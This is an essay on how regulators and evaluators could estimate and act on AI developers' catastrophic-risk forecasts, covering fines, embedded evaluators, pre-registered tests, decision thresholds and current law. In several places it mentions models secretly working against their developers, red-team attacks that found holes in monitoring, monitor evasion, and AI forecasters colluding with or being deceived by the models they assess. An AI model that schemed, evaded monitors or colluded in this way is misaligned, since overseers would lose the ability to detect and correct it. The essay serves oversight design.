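A scoring rule rewards honest forecasts only if the forecaster has nothing larger at stake than the score. Suppose a developer believes that its model has a 10% chance of causing a serious incident within a year. The regulator makes any developer that reports 5% or more buy insurance that costs $500 million and doesn't change the risk. Reporting just under 5% worsens the developer's expected log score by only 0.02. To cancel the saving, the regulator would have to charge about $24 billion per point of log score. A developer that honestly reported 10% and then had an incident would owe about $56 billion. Companies would not accept such a rule, and regulators could not enforce it.

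A fine can be much smaller if it applies only to developers that knowingly understate the risk. Let G be the developer's gain from understating, d the chance that somebody detects it, and F the fine. Understating pays on average unless

d × F > G, so F > G/d

If understating is worth $500 million and the regulator catches it 20% of the time, the fine must exceed $2.5 billion.

| Chance of detection | Minimum fine |
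|---|---|
| 5% | $10 billion |
| 20% | $2.5 billion |
| 50% | $1 billion |
| 80% | $625 million |

If a developer that is caught also loses the $500 million gain, the $2.5 billion falls to $2 billion. Lost customers and lawsuits also count towards the total. Such sums may still exceed what the law allows. The EU's AI Act caps fines for developers of general-purpose models at 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company would need a turnover of about $83 billion for a 3% fine to reach $2.5 billion.

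Improving detection is therefore often more realistic than increasing the fine. It is hard to prove that a developer knowingly understated the risk, and a single incident isn't enough. The regulator has to know what evidence the developer had when it made the forecast, so somebody outside the company needs access to its records.

Fines also do less to correct sincere optimism. A manager who believes the risk is 1 in 100,000 won't expect to pay a fine, although the threat of a large one might persuade the manager to ask the engineers.

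### What outside evaluators can see and publish

Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) report that outside evaluators often get limited access to models, limited information and little time, which can make their evaluations less rigorous. The EU's Code of Practice calls for "appropriate" access but does not define the term.

METR's 2025 review of Anthropic's risk report was unusually thorough for its time. METR saw the unredacted report and a draft of Anthropic's internal review of it. An early version of METR's review listed 23 issues, six of them significant. The published version listed 12, three significant, partly because Anthropic had fixed some of the others. But METR could not directly verify Anthropic's estimates of how much more computing power had gone into the new model than into earlier ones. These estimates mattered because part of the argument was that the new model did not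 differ much from its predecessors. When it published the review, METR said that it had assumed good faith behind many of Anthropic's answers and that its practices would not withstand a developer that tried to game them.

Evaluators have since tested some systems themselves. METR had a staff member spend three weeks attacking parts of Anthropic's internal monitoring, and published the results in March 2026. In October it published the results of a similar exercise at OpenAI with a Redwood Research employee. Both exercises found new vulnerabilities. A developer has much less control over what an attacker finds than over the wording of a questionnaire.

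Embedded evaluators go further by working inside the company. On 15 October, Anthropic announced that six METR employees had company computers, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as its own risk assessment teams. They cannot access customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. Anthropic has two lower tiers of access. Evaluators in the lowest, such as SecureBio, carry out narrow investigations and need the company's approval to publish.

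On 16 November, OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, which trains a model by rewarding success at tasks. Apollo Research will study whether models could secretly work against OpenAI and whether its safeguards would detect this. Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, will review OpenAI's alignment tests. Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of models, will mainly help OpenAI's researchers, so its work is closer to consultancy than to oversight.

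| | Access | Limits on publication |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Close to an employee's, for six people | No veto. Anthropic can require redactions in narrow categories fixed in advance |
| SecureBio at Anthropic | The risk report's chapter on chemical and biological weapons | Anthropic must approve |
| Apollo at OpenAI | Selected models, training data and monitoring records, for four months | OpenAI may request redactions of confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable |
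| Transluce at OpenAI | A handful of models and selected tests, for six weeks | OpenAI may request redactions of non-public information. No results on models that only OpenAI uses |

In September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised access like an employee's, but the agreements fall well short of that. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* states that its access is not comparable to an employee's. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objects that OpenAI often approves the members of the research teams and can choose which staff the teams talk to.

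The limits on talking to staff are especially serious. HeadTopics' *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* reports that Apollo must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with any employee who approaches it and is not on an approved list. No assessor can read the company's internal messages. Under such rules, an investigator at NASA might have met only people who put the chance of losing a shuttle at 1 in 100,000. OpenAI replies that assessors can ask to speak to others, that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, and that it expects to deepen its relationships with assessors.

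thezvi reports in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that even when employees talk to Apollo, it can publish what they say only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions. This is a useful protection because readers at least learn that something is missing.

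Transluce's agreement has a similar gap but handles it better. A developer's most capable models are often unreleased, so the public could read a reassuring report while the worrying results stay private. But Transluce will give its complete findings to the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which can choose to act on them. Transluce will also report which requests for further access OpenAI approved or refused.

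### Confidentiality and the case for publishing

Developers have several reasons for withholding evidence. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that details of computing power and training are commercially sensitive, and that some evidence could help malicious actors. For example, a description of what a monitor misses also shows how to evade it. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI wants time to fix problems before assessors publish them. Companies also worry that an evaluator's staff will carry secrets to a rival. Reuters reports that, to prevent this, companies have discussed having employees watch embedded teams and barring evaluators from working at two developers at once.

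Evaluators can be a security risk too. METR disclosed in August 2026 that attackers had stolen one of its access keys for public models and later probed its systems, though it believes they reached no sensitive information.

These are good reasons to withhold some evidence from the public, but not from a regulator that can protect it. They also don't justify letting the developer alone decide what counts as secret, because commercially important facts are often the ones that determine the risk. Developers and outside reviewers can sometimes agree on what to redact. In its 2025 review, METR checked each of Anthropic's redactions and considered them reasonable on balance, although a few were material to its assessment. In its 2026 study of four developers, METR stated that, except where noted, no redacted information was important to its conclusions.

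Evaluators could make such statements more precise by giving two estimates, one based only on the published evidence and one based on everything they saw. If the estimates were 1% and 3%, readers would know that the redactions hid something important, without learning what it was.

Cotra, who worked on METR's Hugging Face report, thinks it is too early to talk of "verifying" developers' safety claims. She finds the claims too vague to confirm or refute, and thinks no company's claims cover all the important questions about losing control of AI. She wants outside investigators to produce much more evidence and publish as much of it as possible, so that readers don't have to rely on the investigators' judgement.

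She expects three benefits from this. Developers would learn from each other's methods, which they now do mainly through public documents because sharing details privately with a competitor is legally and socially difficult. Scientists outside the industry, who have less to gain from fast progress than company employees, could help set safety standards. Publication would let readers judge the evaluators, making it harder for a developer to get away with hiring a friendly one.

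The last benefit matters most for probability estimates. If an evaluator publishes only its conclusion that the risk is 1%, readers can't tell whether the investigation was careful. If it also publishes the number of runs, the failures and its reasons for excluding doubtful cases, another assessor can redo the calculation and may get 4%.

Cotra concedes that complete transparency is impossible. METR published an account of its methods in the Hugging Face investigation but not its prompts or code, and readers still have to trust that evaluators aren't lying. Publishing test scenarios could also make it easier for developers to train to the test. Evaluators can reduce this risk by publishing results and methods immediately but holding back some scenarios to test later models.

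### Who evaluates the evaluators

An evaluator that depends on the developer has its own reasons to judge it leniently. Anthropic is paying for the embedded evaluators that the consultancy Accenture will provide. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic thinks pooled or government funding would be better. Accenture also has a joint business group with Anthropic, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the developers they assess.

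Refusing payment makes an evaluator only partly independent of developers. METR accepts no compensation for its risk assessments, but developers give it access to their models and let it use them for free. Transluce has a similar arrangement with OpenAI. Both organisations need developers to keep inviting them back. Reuters quotes Rumman Chowdhury, a former US science envoy for AI, as saying that evaluators know their privileged access "comes at a cost".

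METR and Redwood Research have acknowledged this pressure. They stood by their findings on the Hugging Face attack and said they had removed nothing important to their conclusions beyond OpenAI's redactions. But they also said that worry about deterring developers from inviting outsiders in after serious incidents had influenced their judgement calls while writing and editing the report. An evaluator with a legal right of entry would not have to worry about this.

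The study in Gujarat also tested a remedy. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues randomly assigned auditors to some of the factories, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund, and had other people repeat a random sample of their measurements. In the second year, they also paid auditors for accuracy. These auditors were 80% less likely to falsely report that a pollution reading met the standard, and the factories then reduced their emissions. Because the study tested these changes as a package, it doesn't show which mattered most.

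Regulators could copy most of this package for AI. They could charge developers a levy, randomly assign evaluators from an approved list, and have a second team repeat a tenth of the tests. Random assignment would be harder than in Gujarat, because few organisations can evaluate the most advanced models and some already work closely with particular developers. The repeated tests would then matter more, because they can expose a lenient evaluator even if the developer chose it.

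### Filing the evidence before the results

Developers can make selective reporting much harder by committing to a test in advance. Before running it, the developer would file the following with the oversight body:

- the scenarios, the number of runs, and the rule for deciding what counts as a failure
- its forecast of the failure rate, with a range
- a promise to report every run, including any it stops early

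If the scenarios are secret, the developer can file a cryptographic fingerprint of the document instead. The fingerprint reveals nothing about the contents, but if the developer later changes a single word, the document will no longer match it.

Medical research offers some evidence that such commitments matter. Kaplan and Irvin (2015), in *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased over Time*, looked at large US trials of treatments for heart disease. Seventeen of the 30 trials published before 2000 found a significant benefit, compared with two of the 25 published later, when researchers had to register their main outcome in advance. Other changes in medicine may explain part of the drop.

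Filed forecasts also help an oversight body measure a developer's optimism. METR recommended in 2025 that Anthropic make more predictions about its models' performance before testing them, to improve its calibration and reveal surprises. If the observed failure rate is above the developer's forecast in 16 of 20 tests, the oversight body has good evidence that the developer is too optimistic and a rough idea of how far to adjust the developer's next estimate.

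A developer could still cheat by running the tests privately first and filing a plan only if it liked the results. An embedded evaluator who can read the company's computing records has a good chance of noticing those earlier runs.

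## Deciding what to do at a given probability

An oversight body with a good estimate still has to decide whether the risk is high enough to justify doing something about it. The basic rule compares expected losses. Let p be the probability of the harm, L its cost, C the cost of a measure such as delaying a release, and e the share of the expected harm that the measure would avert. Without the measure, the expected loss is pL. With it, the expected loss is C + (1 − e)pL. The measure is worthwhile if the second figure is smaller, which means that

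p × e × L > C, or p > C/(eL)

Suppose a delay would cost $200 million and completely prevent a harm of $50 billion. The delay is justified if the probability of the harm is above 200/50,000, or 0.4%. But a delay prevents harm only if somebody uses the time to fix the model or its safeguards, and the fix may be partial. If the fix prevents half the expected harm, the threshold rises to 0.8%.

Of 250 models with a risk of 0.8%, two would cause the catastrophe if their developers released them without delay. Delaying all 250 would prevent one of the two catastrophes and cost $50 billion in total, as much as that catastrophe would have cost. A body that follows the rule should therefore expect nearly all its delays to look unnecessary in hindsight, and should explain this before it orders the first one.

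### When the estimates disagree

Suppose the body should delay a release if the risk is above 0.8%. The developer puts the risk at 0.1%, and an outside evaluator puts it at 2%. The plain average is 1.05%, so the body should order the delay. Another common method, the geometric mean of the odds, converts each probability into odds, multiplies the two, takes the square root and converts the result back into a probability. This gives about 0.45%, so the release should go ahead. The decision therefore depends on which formula the body uses, a choice most board members would leave to a statistician.

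The right formula for combining the two estimates depends on why the evaluator and the developer disagree. If the evaluator believes that the model can evade the developer's monitoring and the developer believes that it can't, one of them is wrong. The probability of harm is then the plain average of their estimates, provided the body thinks each is equally likely to be right. If they agree on the facts but each has misjudged the risk by some random factor, the geometric mean is usually a better estimate of the risk. The body should therefore ask them to find the step in their reasoning where they differ before it combines their estimates.

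The geometric mean is also more sensitive than the plain average to an understated estimate. If the developer lowers its figure from 0.1% to 0.01%, the geometric mean falls from 0.45% to 0.14%, while the plain average barely changes, from 1.05% to 1.005%. The plain average is more sensitive to an overstated estimate. If the evaluator says 20% instead of 2%, the plain average rises to about 10%, while the geometric mean rises only to 1.6%. Since developers have a financial reason to understate risk, the plain average is the safer default when the evaluator has nothing comparable to gain from overstating it.

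The body can also correct the developer's figure before combining it with the evaluator's. If the developer's past forecasts of test results were typically too low by a factor of three, its 0.1% becomes 0.3%. The plain average rises only to 1.15%, but the geometric mean rises to 0.78%, just below the threshold. The body should base this correction on the developer's record, and be wary of applying it to forecasts of catastrophe if that record covers only mild misbehaviour.

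Without a record, the body can work out how much trust in the developer the decision requires. It would order the delay if the developer's estimate got up to 63% of the weight in a weighted plain average, but only if it got less than 31% in a weighted geometric mean. Board members may find it easier to say whether they trust the developer twice as much as the evaluator than to choose an exact weight.

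### The mean or the upper bound

The expected-loss rule uses the mean probability, averaged over everything the body thinks might be true. The body can check bounds on the probability first. If an upper bound is below the threshold, the body can let the release go ahead without arguing about priors. If a lower bound is above the threshold, it can act at once. It needs the mean only when the threshold lies between the two bounds.

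Oversight bodies also have good reasons to act on the upper bound itself. The mean may depend on a prior the developer chose, and that choice can change the estimated failure rate a hundredfold after a test that finds no failures. Expected value also understates how bad some losses are, because nobody can recover from them. A country might reasonably pay more to avoid a 1% chance of losing $50 billion than to avoid a certain loss of $500 million.

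An upper bound, like Lohn's Plausibility, has the drawback of being high for any model that nobody has tested. If the assessor uses an upper bound for each step of a calculation, the upward bias also compounds. It is better to use means throughout and add one explicit safety margin at the end.

### Whether to test first

More testing is worthwhile only if the result could change the decision. Suppose the oversight body thinks the developer's estimate of 0.1% and the evaluator's estimate of 2% are equally likely to be right, and a delay is the only measure available.

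| | If 2% is right | If 0.1% is right | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected harm averted by the delay | $500 million | $25 million | $262.5 million |
| Cost of the delay | $200 million | $200 million | $200 million |
| Net gain from the delay | $300 million | −$175 million | $62.5 million |

If the body orders the delay without further tests, it gains $62.5 million on average. If a test could show for certain whether the evaluator was right, the body would order the delay only in that case, and would gain half of $300 million, or $150 million, on average. Such a test is therefore worth up to $87.5 million, the difference between the two averages.

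Real tests are less reliable. A test that points to the right estimate 80% of the time is worth $40 million, but one that does so 60% of the time is worth nothing, because the body would order the delay whatever the test showed. Even after a reassuring result, there would still be a 40% chance that the evaluator was right, and the delay would still gain $15 million on average.

Testing also takes time. If the $200 million is the cost of a three-month delay, holding the model back for a two-week test costs about $30 million. This is not an extra cost if the body then orders the full delay, because the two weeks count towards it.

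### Measures between release and delay

An oversight body usually has more than two options. The next table uses invented costs for four measures against the same $50 billion harm. In this example, the body can choose only one measure, and withdrawal is an option only after release.

| Measure | When it fits the evidence | Cost | Share of harm averted | Better than nothing above | Better than milder measures above |
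|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add monitoring | Harm would build up slowly enough for somebody to step in | $10 million | 20% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Restrict use | The risk comes mainly from certain users, tools or kinds of access | $50 million | 40% | 0.25% | 0.4% |
| Delay release | The developer can fix a known problem, and nothing milder contains it | $200 million | 50% | 0.8% | 3% |
| Withdraw the model | People are already using it, and restrictions have failed or would fail | $2 billion | 95% | 4.2% | 7.1% |

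The decision depends on the last column. A delay averts only a little more harm than restricting use but costs four times as much. At a risk of 0.8%, a delay is better than doing nothing, but it is the best choice only if the risk is above 3%.

This also resolves the disagreement about averaging. The plain average, the geometric mean and the evaluator's own 2% all fall between 0.4% and 3%, where restricting use is the best measure. Further testing is worth less too. Knowing for certain who was right would now be worth only $15 million, and the test that is right 80% of the time would be worth nothing, because the body would restrict use whatever the result.

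Ireland's Data Protection Commission, which supervises many large technology companies for the EU, has used graded measures. It reviewed about 180 AI products between 2021 and 2025, usually before launch. In 2024 and 2025 it made recommendations on 59% of AI launches, and 95% launched without a delay caused by the commission, according to Legal 500's *The Data Protection Commission's 2026 AI Insight Report* (2026). The recommendations are not binding, but the commission can use its formal powers if a company ignores a serious concern. William Fry's *DPC AI Report Part 1* (2026) gives the example of an interim injunction in 2024 over X's use of personal data to train its Grok model.

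These numbers show that a regulator can intervene often without delaying many products, but not that the commission intervened enough. The commission was looking for privacy violations, which a company can often correct after launch, whereas some of the harms in AI risk reports would be irreversible.

### Who has to prove what, and when a measure ends

When the evidence is weak, the decision goes against whoever carries the burden of proof. For example, if the threshold is 0.8% and the estimate ranges from 0.1% to 2%, the release goes ahead when the oversight body must show that the model is dangerous, but not when the developer must show that it is safe.

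The developer should usually carry the burden of proof, because it holds most of the evidence, can most easily produce more, and profits from the release. If the oversight body carries the burden, the developer has a reason not to investigate, since the results of any test could count against its model. Ireland's Data Protection Commission (DPC) places part of the burden on companies. A&O Shearman's *Irish Supervisory Authority DPC Publishes AI Insights Report* (2026) notes that the commission may ask a company to pause a launch if the company offers only general, unsupported claims of compliance.

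One objection to placing a strict burden of proof on developers is that it could amount to a ban, because nobody can prove that a model's chance of causing a catastrophe is below one in a million. One compromise is to shift the burden to them only after a specified event, such as a serious incident, a model reaching a dangerous level of capability, or a developer refusing to hand over records. The standard of proof can also be lower for milder measures. An oversight body might order monitoring on the evaluator's word alone, but require stronger evidence before ordering a model's withdrawal.

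Each measure should have a written condition for lifting it, set when the measure begins. Otherwise the developer will press for an early end as its losses mount, and officials may keep the measure in place for fear of blame if something goes wrong. A clear condition also lets the developer know what to fix.

The condition also has to account for repeated attempts, because a developer that can retake a test often enough will probably pass it by luck. The body should therefore count every attempt, require a real change to the model or its safeguards between attempts, and use scenarios that the developer hasn't seen.

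### Risk thresholds

The expected-loss rule can justify risks that regulators forbid in other industries. If a life is valued at $10 million, a harm of $50 billion is equivalent to 5,000 deaths, and the rule would let a developer release a model with a 0.7% chance of causing that much harm. The UK's Health and Safety Commission regarded a chance above 0.01% a year as unacceptable for accidents that kill 1,000 people during the transport of dangerous substances.

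*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) examines how regulators and AI companies could use risk thresholds, which are limits on acceptable risk. Many industries set two. Above the upper threshold, no benefit justifies the risk. Between the two, the operator must keep reducing the risk until the cost of reducing it further would be "grossly disproportionate" to the benefit. For a member of the public living near a British nuclear plant, the upper threshold is a one in 10,000 chance of death per year and the lower threshold is one in a million.

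In the middle band, the expected-loss rule still applies but is weighted towards safety. If "grossly disproportionate" means the cost is more than three times the benefit, the threshold for the delay falls from 0.8% to about 0.27%. Even the geometric mean of 0.45% would then justify the delay, if no milder measure were available.

Copying a limit from another industry is hard because existing limits vary widely. For accidents that kill 1,000 people, the limits on acceptable risk that Koessler and colleagues found range from one in a million a year for transporting dangerous substances in the UK to one in 100 billion for Swiss tunnels and fixed installations, a factor of 100,000. A limit also has to specify which risks it covers. The US once had separate limits of 30 in a million for debris, toxic gas and blast from rocket launches, but replaced them with a single limit of 100 in a million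 for all three together. A limit for sabotage alone should likewise be stricter than a limit for everything a model might do.

The main argument for thresholds is that they commit people in advance. A company that has spent a billion dollars on a model will find reasons to accept whatever risk its assessors report, but doing so is harder if it has already published a limit. Thresholds also make different risks comparable, so that a company doesn't spend heavily on preventing one danger while ignoring a larger one.

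The main argument against risk thresholds is that estimates of AI risk are still unreliable. A threshold also makes it more tempting to lower an estimate, because everyone can see the consequences of a higher one. Koessler and colleagues suggest having different assessors estimate different steps. For example, one could estimate the chance that an attacker obtains a pathogen, and another the chance that the attacker releases it. No assessor could then easily adjust their answer to keep the combined probability under the threshold. Whoever multiplies the answers still has to allow for causes the steps share.

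Koessler and colleagues conclude that risk thresholds should inform decisions but not determine them. They think the most important use is indirect. A company or regulator would work out which capabilities, with which safeguards, would push the risk above the limit, and then test for those capabilities. Suppose the limit were one in 1,000, and evaluators estimated with a risk model that the risk would exceed it once an AI could guide a beginner through making a particular weapon. They would then test for that ability, which they can measure much more reliably than the risk.

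Using a probability threshold to inform a release decision, rather than determine it, is sensible while two competent assessors' estimates can differ by a factor of 20. But a company may treat such a threshold as one it can ignore. Koessler and colleagues suggest avoiding this by having the threshold automatically trigger a procedure, while leaving the outcome open. For example, a developer that crosses the threshold could have to notify its board or the regulator, or pay for another round of outside tests. The regulator could still allow the release if it had good reason to think the estimate was wrong, but it could not claim to be unaware of the estimate.

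### A tripwire made of forecasts

The economist Jason Abaluck proposes a more direct role for forecasts in *Conditional Regulation of Frontier AI with Automated Insider Forecasts* (2026). A government agency or its contractor would run several AI forecasters with read-only access to every leading developer's code, training runs and research notes. Each forecaster would estimate the probability of specified disasters over the next one, three, six and twelve months if the developer carried on as planned. If the combined estimate crossed a set threshold, the developer would have to pause work on more advanced models while people carried out an extensive audit. The developer could resume once the forecast risk of resuming had stayed low enough for a fixed period.

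Abaluck's proposal has two strengths. It could trigger action before a model shows a dangerous capability, whereas a capability test can only detect one that already exists. It also sets a condition for ending the pause, and rightly bases it on what the risk would be if work resumed. The risk during a pause will be low because the work has stopped, so a body that used that figure would lift the pause too early.

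False alarms could be a serious problem. Suppose a developer's true risk is safely below the tripwire, but each weekly forecast has a 1% chance of crossing it by mistake. If the errors are independent, the developer has a 41% chance of at least one unnecessary pause in a year. With five such developers, the chance that at least one of them is paused unnecessarily rises to 93%. Requiring two crossings in a row would lower the figure for one developer to about 0.5%. The improvement would be smaller in practice, because a forecaster that misreads a document one week will probably misread it again the next. An oversight body could also set the level for ending a pause well below the level for starting one, so that small fluctuations don't repeatedly stop and restart the work.

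Abaluck suggests that the combined figure might be the highest of the individual risks. This would understate the total if the risks are separate. With five independent risks of 0.9% each, the chance that at least one occurs is 4.4%, but the combined figure would be 0.9%, which is too low to set off a tripwire at 1%.

The AI forecasters may also be wrong or deceived. Abaluck wants them tested first on more frequent events, such as the benchmark results of unreleased models, and used alongside human superforecasters until they are equally accurate. AI systems have since matched superforecasters on ordinary questions, but this plan depends on conditional questions, on which their accuracy is less established. The agency would use forecasters from different developers and keep their identities secret, to make it harder for them to collude with the models being assessed. Developers that deliberately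 hid information would face penalties up to criminal liability. Abaluck concedes that nobody could entirely prevent the models from hiding code.

The largest gap is that the level of the tripwire is unspecified. Abaluck gives only an extreme example, that a risk of extinction above 10% within a year would demand immediate action, and leaves the rest to later work. The forecasts would also show that action is needed but not which action, because they don't compare the risk under different responses. For now, the idea is better suited to deciding when to start an audit than when to order a pause. An unnecessary audit does far less harm than an unnecessary pause, and the audit results would show how often the alarm is false.

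### Harms and costs without a price

Some harms, such as damage to democracy or the loss of privacy, have no obvious price. Leaving them out of the calculation values them at zero. The body can instead calculate how bad the catastrophe would have to be to justify the delay. At a probability of 0.45%, and with the catastrophe valued at $50 billion, the $200 million delay averts only $112.5 million of expected harm. The delay is worth its cost only if the catastrophe would be as bad as losing about $89 billion. Board members who can't put a price on democratic decline may still be able to judge whether it would make the catastrophe nearly twice as bad.

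The cost of delay is just as easy to get wrong. A developer's lost revenue doesn't include the model's benefits to patients, scientists and businesses. Koessler and colleagues note that revenue may not reflect benefits such as fundamental scientific advances. If the true cost to society is $600 million, the threshold for a delay that averts half the harm rises from 0.8% to 2.4%.

A delay may also avert less harm than expected, because customers can switch to a rival's model. If it averts only a tenth of the harm, the threshold is 4%. If the rival's model is more dangerous, no probability would justify the delay. This is a strong argument against one company delaying alone, but a much weaker one against a delay imposed by a regulator that can apply the same rule to every company in its market. Koessler and colleagues warn that if each developer counts only the risk it adds to what competitors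 are doing anyway, all of them may behave recklessly because they expect the others to.

### What the law allows now

The EU has the broadest powers over the most advanced models. Its AI Act requires their developers to assess and reduce risks of large-scale harm, and the voluntary Code of Practice sets out how. Under the Code, a developer estimates the probability and severity of each such risk, compares them with criteria it set in advance, and goes ahead only if it finds the risk acceptable. The estimate can be a number, a range or a description in words, so a developer can comply without giving a probability that anyone could score. Soares (2026) reports in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* that Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI have signed the Code and Meta has not. Meta must still follow the Act.

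Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission's AI Office has been able to demand documents, test models, order corrections and impose fines. It shares this work with national authorities (Help Net Security, *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope*, 2026), and a panel of 60 independent experts advises it. On 11 September, after the incidents involving OpenAI's agents, a Commission spokesman said that in extreme cases the Commission could also restrict, withdraw or recall a model. *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that this was the first time the Commission had publicly raised a recall in connection with specific incidents.

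These powers cover every measure in the table of graded responses, but the Commission has begun with the mildest, sending its first formal requests for information in late August. According to the more detailed account in Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*, it wrote to more than 30 companies about copyright and summaries of training data. It separately asked developers it has not named about safety, security, outside evaluations and monitoring after release. Some news reports instead describe the more than 30 companies as answering questions about safety.

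A request for information gives the Commission a way to test a developer's risk estimate, though it is not a finding that the company has broken the law. The Commission can fine the developer for incorrect, incomplete or misleading information, and can evaluate the model if the answers are inadequate. Proving that a developer gave false information about its failed tests is much easier than proving that it knowingly understated a probability.

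American states have weaker powers. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish how they assess and manage catastrophic risk. It defines this as a risk of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. Developers must normally report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect in January 2027, imposes similar duties but allows only 72 hours for reporting. Neither law requires developers to give a numerical probability or seek approval before a release. California's maximum fine is $1 million per violation, compared with the $200 million that the delay in the example would cost.

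The United States has no comparable federal law. *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies* (Mills, 2026) reports that Senators Brian Schatz and Mark Warner introduced a bill on 24 September 2026 that would create a permanent AI Safety Board in the Department of Commerce, with fines of up to $250,000 per violation per day. At the maximum rate, fines for a single violation would take 800 days to reach $200 million. Other lawmakers have proposed requiring developers to build in a way to shut their models down. Even without such laws, the federal government ordered Anthropic in June to suspend foreign nationals' access to two models.

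None of these laws sets a probability at which an oversight body must act. The EU presumes that extra safety duties apply to a model if its training used more than 10²⁵ calculations. The amount of computation is easy to measure but only loosely related to risk. Koessler and colleagues consider such thresholds useful for deciding which models to examine, but not for deciding whether a release is safe.

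### What Anthropic's policy commits it to

Developers' own policies fill some of this gap, but they bind a company only as far as it chooses. Until February 2026, Anthropic's policy was not to train or release a model without adequate safeguards for its capabilities. It then dropped the commitment to stop in cases where a competitor had already released a similar system, as City AM's *Anthropic ditches AI safety policy to keep up with OpenAI* reports. Anthropic argues that if careful developers pause alone, the least careful ones will set the pace of development.

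Under the version in force since 8 July, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company publishes a risk report every three to six months and explains whether the benefits of its models justify the risks. The chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy decide whether the assessment is adequate and whether to go ahead. They must then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that helps oversee the company. Most stronger steps depend on conditions that have nothing to do with the risk rating:

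| What happens | What triggers it |
|---|---|
| The board and the Trust must approve the report | The decision to go ahead relies heavily on the argument that competitors' models make Anthropic's own contribution to the risk smaller |
| Outsiders must review the full report | It covers a model past the threshold for automating AI research, and the public version leaves out important information. The Trust can also request a review at any time |
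| Anthropic delays development or release until it has a strong safety argument | It has such a model or soon will, and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one |
| Anthropic delays until its safeguards match its competitors' | It has such a model, and strong evidence that every competitor with one can make a strong safety argument |

The policy therefore required no action, such as a delay, a new safeguard or the board's approval, when Anthropic raised its rating for misalignment from "very low" to "low" in August. The Trust could have requested an outside review but had not done so, according to thezvi. METR reviewed the misalignment section anyway, but the higher rating had not obliged Anthropic to arrange this. Anthropic says it remains free to pause whenever it thinks it should, but this does not commit it to pausing.

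In the autumn, Anthropic reached the threshold for automating AI research. By 10 November, the company had changed its share-sale filing from "may imminently meet" the threshold to "has met" it, according to Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026). The Swedish site, citing the Financial Times, also reports that Anthropic had activated part of its policy. Any future risk report that covers a model that meets the threshold and leaves out important information must now go to outside reviewers, but a delay would still depend on what competitors have.

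Anthropic can also rewrite its thresholds. Between April and July 2026, it reworded its AI research threshold twice and its threshold for new biological and chemical weapons once. It described some of the changes as clarifications, and the AI research threshold has proved hard to define. But the July version specifies that the AI research threshold is not met if AI greatly speeds up research while other factors keep overall progress steady or slowing. thezvi's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* calls the policy "a plan of action, not a set of commitments".

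In thezvi's view, developers should honour a threshold even when they think crossing it did no harm, because they will always find reasons for an exception when a release is close. An oversight body could enforce this without choosing the thresholds itself. It could require each developer to file its thresholds and the action it will take if each is crossed, and let later changes apply only to models whose training had not yet begun.
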